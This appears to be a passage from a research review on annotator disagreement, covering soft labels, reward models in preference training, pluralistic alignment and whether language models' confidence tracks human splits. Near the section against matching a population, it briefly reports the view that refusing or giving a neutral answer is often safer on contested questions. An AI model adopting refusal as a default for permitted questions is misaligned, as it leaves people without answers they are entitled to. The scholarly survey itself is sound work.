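Training adjusts the model in small steps that reduce the loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the slope of the loss with respect to an answer's raw score is the model's probability minus the target. If the model outputs 0.9 for this comment, the soft label of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.3, so training lowers the score for "toxic", while the majority label of 1 gives a slope of −0.1, so training raises it.

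Training on majority labels doesn't always push a model's output to 1. Suppose 60% of the population would call each of many similar comments toxic, and five people label each comment. The majority label will be "toxic" for about 68% of the comments. A model that can't tell them apart minimizes its average loss by outputting 0.68, which is still higher than the 60% of people who would vote "toxic".

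Labels drawn at random from the annotators give the same loss on average as the whole distribution, as in temperature scaling. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew a new label for each CIFAR-10H photograph at the start of every pass through the data, and compared this method with training on soft labels and majority labels. The log loss against the annotators' votes was 0.505 with sampled labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. With five labels per photograph, sampling did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586).

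The researchers also shuffled the vote distributions among the photographs, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten categories. This drop is weak evidence about the value of disagreement, because shuffling also gave most photographs the wrong majority label. Swapping votes only among photographs with the same majority label would have been a better test.

### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

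Much of this work builds on *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CIFAR-10H. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on the vote shares and, for comparison, on the original single labels. Training on vote shares (soft labels) raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test photographs. On pictures further from the training data, such as zebras that the model should call horses, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4% and reduced log loss from 2.9 to 1.8. It also made the classifiers much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

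This comparison changes two things at once, because fifty new votes per photograph reveal how people disagree and can also correct a wrong label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by adding a third set of labels, the majority labels from the new votes. Any gain from replacing the original labels with the new majority labels comes from correction, and any further gain comes from the soft labels.

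Pavlovic and colleagues used two datasets of small grayscale digits. MNIST contains real handwriting, labeled with the digit the writer intended, so a 7 that looks like a 1 still has the label 7. Ambiguous-MNIST contains synthetic blends of two digits, and its labels come from a model. They chose about 3,000 images from the first and 2,500 from the second, deliberately including many hard ones, and recruited 480 annotators, who gave each image about six annotations on average. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image showed each of the ten digits. In the main version of the soft labels, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", so an annotator who says yes to 7 and is unsure about 1 contributes two thirds to 7 and one third to 1.

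The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones. Annotators disagreed to some extent on 40% of the MNIST images and 81% of the synthetic ones.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks six times each. The table gives the results for LeNet, the most accurate of the three. Accuracy is measured against the new majority label, and KL divergence against the annotators' distribution. Each cell gives the results of training on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, in that order.

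| Test images | Accuracy (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agree | 93.9 / 93.5 / 95.2 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.18 |
| MNIST, annotators disagree | 73.9 / 73.7 / 76.6 | 2.21 / 1.66 / 0.67 |
| Synthetic, annotators agree | 77.7 / 92.5 / 96.5 | 0.53 / 0.27 / 0.26 |
| Synthetic, annotators disagree | 56.3 / 60.7 / 65.1 | 1.61 / 0.91 / 0.48 |

On MNIST, where few labels had changed, correction didn't improve accuracy and soft labels added 2 to 3 points. On the synthetic images that annotators agreed about, accuracy rose by almost 19 points, but 15 of those came from correcting the labels. Without the third set of labels, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of soft labels. Soft labels still added about 4 points on both kinds of synthetic image, so the accuracy gain Peterson and colleagues reported is probably not just an effect of correcting labels.

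The effect on calibration was larger. On images that divided the annotators, soft labels cut the KL divergence by about half or more compared with the new majority labels. On images they agreed about, LeNet's divergence hardly changed. Soft-label training minimizes this divergence on the training images, so this measure favors it, but Brier scores improved too (from 0.281 to 0.189 on the disputed MNIST images). Soft labels also made confidence follow human doubt more closely. Late in training on MNIST, the correlation between LeNet's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels.

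Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six good annotations per image are enough for large calibration gains. But each of their annotators judged all ten digits separately, which gives more information than the single choice annotators made for CIFAR-10H, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The experiment is also very small, with about 2,000 training images per dataset and fewer than a hundred synthetic test images on which annotators were unanimous. On the disputed MNIST images, the accuracy gain was statistically significant for only two of the three networks. Pavlovic and colleagues chose simple digits and small networks to rule out other causes of difficulty and to limit memorization, and they warn against assuming similar results for natural photographs, medical images or text. In a first check on photographs, which included a small vision transformer, soft labels again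 made confidence vary less between training runs.

### Soft labels for text

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, used text as well as images: the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI; 3,700 texts rated for politeness by about seven people each; and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. They kept large pretrained models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Each cell gives the result for majority labels, then for soft labels. The last column gives the correlation between the entropy of the model's output and that of the vote.

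| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.5 / 78.1 | 0.596 / 0.406 | 0.35 / 0.49 |
| Sentence pairs | 51.8 / 55.3 | 0.367 / 0.319 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
| Politeness | 52.0 / 52.0 | 0.430 / 0.361 | 0.23 / 0.29 |

In Singh and colleagues' results, KL divergence fell by 32% for the photographs, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness. The average is about 20%, not the 32% they report. The entropy correlation rose by 61% on average, as they report, but from a low level. On both text datasets, it stayed below 0.3 even with soft labels.

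The title is misleading too. Singh and colleagues call the annotators' disagreement epistemic uncertainty, but most researchers would call it aleatoric, because the annotators would still disagree even if the model could predict every vote exactly. They also don't measure whether the model can tell when it lacks knowledge. When they revised the paper in July 2026, they renamed it *Distributions In, Distributions Out* and mostly dropped the word "epistemic".

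Label smoothing might achieve the same gains without extra annotators. It takes a little probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the answers. With three answers and a smoothing strength of 0.3, every training target becomes 80–10–10, whether the annotators agreed or not. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared soft labels with five strengths of smoothing on ChaosNLI, this time training the whole language model.

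| Training labels | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.036 |
| Smoothing, strength 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 | 0.077 |
| Soft labels | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.098 |

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence but didn't improve the entropy correlation, which never rose above 0.489 at any smoothing strength. Smoothing makes a model less confident in general, but the model can learn which items divide people only from real votes. Soft labels kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 annotators and tested against the other 20 (0.577, compared with at most 0.417 for smoothing). Soft labels worsened ECE measured against the majority label, as the oracle argument of Baan and colleagues predicts.

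A developer who wants to use a model's output to find divisive items needs considerably more annotators per item than one who only wants reasonable vote shares on average. With three annotators per item, Kohli's model achieved 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. With twenty, it achieved 94% and 89%. Entropy correlation needs more annotators because entropy also depends on how many people chose each of the less popular answers, while a few votes give a fair estimate of the majority's share. On 990 items from a content-safety dataset, three annotators gave 90% of the possible improvement in KL divergence and 62% in entropy correlation.

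### Predicting each annotator

A soft label records how many annotators said "toxic" but not which ones. If the same people tend to disagree for the same reasons, a model can learn more by predicting each person's labels separately.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with a shared core and a separate small output layer for each annotator. They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had checked for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The majority vote of the 18 predictions scored 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts. Results on six emotion-detection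 tasks were mixed.

The spread of the predicted votes also matched real disagreement better than the ordinary model's output probability did. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so separate predictions aren't needed to estimate how much people disagree, though they are needed if it matters who disagrees.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer or moderator choose whose ratings count by specifying a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the results. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

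Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for toxic comments. Their juries included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied. This changed the classification of 14% of the comments. The choice of annotators therefore has practical consequences, although the 14% figure doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

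A compromise is to predict labels for groups of annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperformed both majority labels and separate models for each annotator, and required less computation.

### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, researchers have compared such methods in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi. The first included both text and images and attracted few entries. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and misogyny. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe the third in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The two tasks were to predict the distribution of annotators' labels for each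 item and to predict each annotator's own label.

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's label, then added up the predictions to get the distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which showed a large language model ten earlier labels from an annotator and asked how that person would label a new item. Such examples greatly improved the winning system's results, while demographic information such as age and gender made almost no difference. But another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model.

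However, a system can predict the distribution of labels without predicting each annotator's label. On irony, one that used no information about annotators tied for first place. Predicting individual labels was also hard. The winner got 28.9% of the individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline.

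All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore measured how well systems predict the labels of people whose earlier labels they were trained on. It didn't test new annotators, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, although a public platform usually deals with new people.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Soft labels don't teach a model to identify its own uncertainty. As with the X-rays, a model that can't tell two kinds of comment apart scores best by outputting their average vote share. That average may be 0.6, which the model also outputs for comments it has correctly learned split readers 60–40. More annotators per comment would make the targets more precise but wouldn't change this output.

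Predicting individual annotators' labels has the same problem. In the hate speech data, no annotator labeled the post "I am beginning to think being straight is misconduct" hateful, but 56% of the votes predicted by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model were for "hateful". Someone who saw only the predictions would mistake the model's error for disagreement among the annotators. The predicted votes were more evenly split on average when the model got the majority label wrong, but in some cases they agreed on the wrong label.

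A model's ordinary uncertainty can't substitute for human disagreement either. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared the two across 29 models. For a group of smaller models trained on single labels, the correlation between output entropy and the entropy of the human vote was 0.39 on one part of ChaosNLI and −0.01 on the other.

Some researchers therefore estimate the two uncertainties separately. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) combines soft labels with a Bayesian method that estimates the model's own uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), training on annotator disagreement raised the aleatoric estimate's score from 0.356 to 0.785, while the epistemic estimate's score stayed at about 0.28.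 This is expected because the model's design keeps the two estimates separate.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can rise and fall together even when they are mathematically separate. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a system that reads facial expressions. Faces that divided annotators mostly had high aleatoric uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs mostly had high epistemic uncertainty. But on ordinary faces, both estimates rose with human disagreement, with correlations of 0.66 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 for the epistemic one. A high epistemic estimate could therefore mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that people disagree about the face.

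## Preference training and pluralistic alignment

Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons instead of labels. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If annotators split 60–40 over two answers, the chatbot can learn about the split only through the scores.

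### From a split vote to a score gap

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To match a 60–40 vote, the gap has to be $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

Very different situations can lead to this gap. Everyone may find A slightly better but choose B 40% of the time because their decisions are partly random. Or 60% of people may strongly prefer A and always choose it, while the other 40% feel just as strongly about B. Hardly anyone in the first population would mind getting B, but either answer would displease a large group in the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 review of the statistics, notes that the standard formula assumes all annotators share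 a single preference mechanism. As with the X-rays, the gap can also come from ignorance, if annotators agree on every pair but the model can't tell which answer they prefer.

A vote also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers value the answer that omits the grant 1 point more, and 20% value the answer that mentions it 20 points more, then the answer that mentions it is better by 3.2 points on average. But it loses the vote 80–20, so its score ends up 1.39 points lower.

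Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Ratings of each answer would make this possible, but the researchers warn that averages give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which can also be dangerous.

They also prove that if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. This ranking can contradict what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60–40, but B gets the higher score because it wins 70% of all its comparisons and A wins only 60%. The gap between their fitted scores implies that only 42% of people prefer A to B. A's supporters could prevent this by pretending to like B least, which illustrates the incentive to misreport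 that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, their proposed remedy, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

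where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who they are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers did not tell the model which instruction applied to each comparison. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the model's scores with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two instructions.

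They then ranked answers by the bottom of their score distributions instead of the mean, which penalizes answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. They tested this on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers. With a version that predicts probabilities for a list of possible scores, the change reduced the share of these prompts on which the reward model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

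The conflict here was between two instructions, not between groups of people with different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the spread should not represent uncertainty from limited data, but the training loss can't enforce this. A wide spread fits mixed results equally well when the model lacks the information that would explain why one answer won.

### When annotators diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on real disagreement from the individual annotations behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The study counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

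A hand-checked sample suggests that taste was the main reason. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the diverging pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of both. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. (A pair could have several causes.)

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could detect strongly diverging pairs. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a diverging pair as more disputed than a pair on which people agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

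| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
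| Probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The gap between single scores was slightly worse than guessing at identifying disputed pairs. Training on every annotator's label made the model less confident without helping it find those pairs. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, its average probability for the preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues' loss, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, improved detection without reducing accuracy. With a detection score of 0.65, the best model still ranks about a third of such comparisons wrongly.

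In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating on the answers people disagreed about most. Part of this drop may be an artifact, since the average ratings of such answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, and this narrower range would lower even a good model's correlation.

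### What comparisons cannot determine

In the bell-curve model, comparisons alone can't show how large the spreads are in absolute terms. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number never changes the predicted votes. For example, a 60–40 vote requires the fraction inside $\Phi$ to be about 0.25. The means must then differ by 0.36 if both answers have a spread of 1, or by 3.6 if both have a spread of 10.

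They add two yes-or-no labels per answer: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. With thresholds of −1 and 1, for example, probabilities of 84% and 16% imply a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, while probabilities of 60% and 40% imply the same mean but a spread of about 4. A small reward model trained on MultiPref with these labels picked the better answer 78–82% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the bell curve alone and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, so the resulting spread may not match the spread of opinion among people.

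Pairwise comparisons also hide how a population divides. If half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. Asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the first population puts B first and a third of the second does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying types of annotators requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairwise choices aren't enough.

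In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept this limit and try only to reproduce the votes. They train a weighted committee of reward models, fitting each one to the errors of those before it. If 60% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, models with 60% of the weight should score A higher. On four datasets, committees of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that gives its whole vote to one answer. This comparison favors the committee, since a single Bradley–Terry model can also output 60%. The committee's advantage is that developers can train a separate chatbot on each member, giving each chatbot a consistent viewpoint.

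Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble is a useful, if imperfect, sign that the models lack knowledge. Halpern and colleagues train their committee to disagree whenever people do, so they lose that sign.

### One spread with two readings

The most flexible of these methods mixes human disagreement with the model's own uncertainty. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times for one answer gives a distribution that can have any shape, including separate peaks for people who love the answer and people who hate it. On HelpSteer2, the helpfulness scores had separate peaks more often when people disagreed, at 63.2% of the answers that received both low and high ratings. But they also had separate peaks for 37.6% of the answers that annotators rated within one point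 of each other.

Wang and colleagues also used the samples to decide which of the model's choices to trust. They discarded the 30% of choices for which the scores of the two best answers overlapped most. Accuracy on the rest rose from 50.8% to 57.0% for mathematics problems and from 44.7% to 48.3% for hard science questions. The overlap here reflected the model's own uncertainty, since these questions have correct answers, but a wide spread of scores from this model could also reflect a division of opinion.

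Researchers disagree on which reading is right. *RewardUQ* (2026) adopts the common assumption that disagreement is noise in the votes, which makes all uncertainty about the score itself epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) likewise estimates one reward for everyone, but allows some annotators to choose less reliably than others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the width of its score distribution to represent the model's confidence and the distribution's peaks to represent disagreement among annotators.

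The methods of Siththaranjan, Zhang, Fang and Wang and their colleagues all output a single spread per answer, with no separate estimate of the model's own uncertainty. Predicting pairs of labels, as Johnson and colleagues did for photographs, could provide that estimate. MultiPref already has four labels for each comparison, so it could supply the pairs.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Even a perfect forecast of how people would split on a question wouldn't determine what a chatbot should answer. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions, and confidence plays a different role in each.

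An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The model might give the same reply whether opinion is split 60–40 or 80–20, because both views are reasonable in either case. It needs to be confident about which views belong in the reply and whether it has included them all. Presenting a weak view next to a strong one can create a false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each view, although they note that language models had difficulty doing so. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such answers directly.

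A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that the user or developer chooses, such as an ethical theory or a culture. Its confidence depends on that choice, and a strict ethical theory may allow only one answer. Steering by a broad label such as nationality risks stereotyping, because people within the group disagree.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Its probabilities are vote shares, so if the population splits 60–40 on a question, the model should give the majority answer a probability of 60%, however much it knows. This suits a researcher simulating a survey better than it suits a single user, as Wagner and Abend's flat-Earth example showed. If the model samples its answers 60–40, it agrees with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time, whereas it would agree 60% of the time if it always gave the majority answer.

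### Whether preference training narrows the range of answers

Ordinary RLHF doesn't train a model to match a distribution of answers. If A scores 0.41 higher than B, a chatbot that only maximizes its score will always give A. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of A against B by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, which happens to match the vote, and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

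Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training on multiple-choice questions from international surveys. They measured the distance between a model's answers and a population's on a scale where 0 means identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The models' answers also became less varied. Almost every other comparison showed the same pattern.

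These results don't isolate preference training, because developers also train chatbots on example conversations. Alpaca, a version of the first LLaMA fine-tuned only on examples, also moved further from American respondents, though its distance rose only from 0.38 to 0.41. The models are also old, and multiple-choice questions differ from ordinary use.

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues did not test the cause, which could be preference training, shared training data or text that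 other models had written.

A model's answers can become less varied without covering fewer viewpoints. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 argument that the longer answers of aligned models typically include several perspectives. If so, a model could give nearly the same answer every time and still mention both sides of a question that divides people 60–40. It would have become less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

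### Why raters split on safety labels

Developers also use human judgments to teach models which answers are unsafe, and a model that matches the annotators' votes can copy their misunderstandings. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts which conversations that person calls unsafe. One rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

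Some annotators had misread the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's response, but marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Others had found gaps in the instructions. They objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted such responses, but the instructions didn't specify how to rate them.

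Other differences were between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. For most groups, the rules describing how they differed from the overall majority identified conversations that the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe.

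Each cause of disagreement needs a different response: better training for annotators who misread the task, clearer instructions where there are gaps, and deliberation where values differ. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule requires a value judgment. The group differences are tentative because, with only 350 conversations, a rule may rest on a handful of cases. Oesterling and colleagues also warn against using group membership to predict an individual's views.

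They suggest adding underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined policy flags whatever any group considers harmful. This protects minorities who see a harm that others miss, but it would also keep rules that come from a group misreading the task, and it can only make the policy stricter.

### The case against matching a population

A distributionally pluralistic model would repeat the majority's views in most of its answers, even when the majority is wrong or prejudiced. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Somebody then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a threshold of public support would still allow answers that express a popular prejudice.

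As a safeguard, developers can remove the most extreme reward models from a committee, and Halpern and colleagues prove that this doesn't lose much accuracy in matching the votes. But "extreme" means far from the population's preferences, not harmful, so the filter could remove models that reflect a small minority's correct view and keep those that reflect a large majority's prejudice. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split.

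Choosing how to combine people's interests is also a value judgment. Suppose answer A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and 1 point to the other 40%, while answer B is worth 6 points to everyone. A has the higher average, 6.4 against 6, but B is much better for the worst-off. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that runs from maximizing the average to protecting the worst-off person, and the votes can't determine which one to use.

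Collecting votes also doesn't settle whose votes to collect. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general chatbot should represent but have no answer. A company's own customers are not a neutral choice, though the company might think they are. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that matched the customers perfectly would leave out the grant four times out of five, including when the student asking has a low income.

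## Comparisons of language models with human annotators

People who use a language model to label text rarely train it themselves, and they rarely have many human votes on each item. If an ordinary model's confidence fell where people disagree, they could use it to find the disputed items with almost no extra work or expense. Studies comparing models with human annotators have found results ranging from a clear drop in confidence on these items to hardly any.

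### Three signals of uncertainty

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can serve as a measure of its confidence in a yes-or-no label. A second measure is stated confidence, the percentage a model writes when asked how confident it is. A third is disagreement among answers, either from one model that answers the same question several times or from several models that each answer once.

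Cost and access often decide which confidence signal people use. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that Anthropic doesn't give developers token probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. Asking a model the same question ten times costs about ten times as much as asking once, whereas stated confidence comes in the same reply as the answer.

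No signal is clearly best at predicting a model's own mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals on 50 hard science questions for GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement among repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the token probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. But stated confidence worked best for deciding which answers to discard, and with only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, while the entropy of the token probabilities did so 70% of the time.

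A signal that predicts a model's mistakes well may not predict human disagreement well. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for a model to estimate the share of annotators who would give a positive label, using data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In the first, the model stated the share directly. In the second, it predicted the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers used the frequency of each answer as the share. The stated share tracked the variance of the human votes more closely in 95% of 120 comparisons, but the repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label.

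This is partly because the model does a different task in each version. If it correctly predicts that 60% of readers would call a comment toxic and 40% would not, it should still answer "toxic" all ten times when asked for the most likely label, so its answers would suggest that everyone agrees. Ni and colleagues did not test token probabilities, which they say earlier work had found ineffective for this purpose.

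A model's repeated answers also vary too little to stand in for a group of people. In the tweet-labelling experiment of *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the median agreement between runs of the same model was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the human majority label was only 0.54. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models' answers to surveys had distributions that were stable across runs and resembled each other, but most were far from the human distribution by a strict measure.

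### Stated confidence on split decisions

Burleigh, of the online education service Khan Academy, provides some of the clearest evidence that language models state lower confidence where people disagree. High school students discussed mathematics problems with a chatbot, and three experts judged whether each student had shown a particular piece of understanding. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 of the 2,100 decisions and split 2–1 on the other 213. Three small models then made the same decisions and stated the probability that each judgment was correct.

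| Model | Confidence when experts agreed | Confidence when experts split | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.53 |

If the scores followed bell curves, Claude Haiku's difference would mean that a random split decision scores lower than a random unanimous one about 79% of the time. For Gemini, which stated only three different values, the figure would be about 65%. All three models were also less confident about decisions that took the experts longer.

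The scores are still poor forecasts of the vote. On split decisions, 67% of the experts chose the majority answer, but Claude Haiku's average confidence was 83% and Gemini's was 98%. The scores are also poor estimates of accuracy. Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.066 on unanimous decisions to 0.374 on split ones, which implies that it matched the majority on about 61% of the split decisions. Claude Haiku's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.209.

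In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three other models for a probability for each category instead of a single confidence score. One dataset contained news sentences that five annotators had each labeled as factual, opinion or mixed. Among the sentences a model labeled factual, the share of annotators who agreed generally rose with the model's probability for that label. The same was true of sentences it labeled opinion, but not of those it labeled mixed. The probabilities therefore contain some information about the votes beyond what the label provides.

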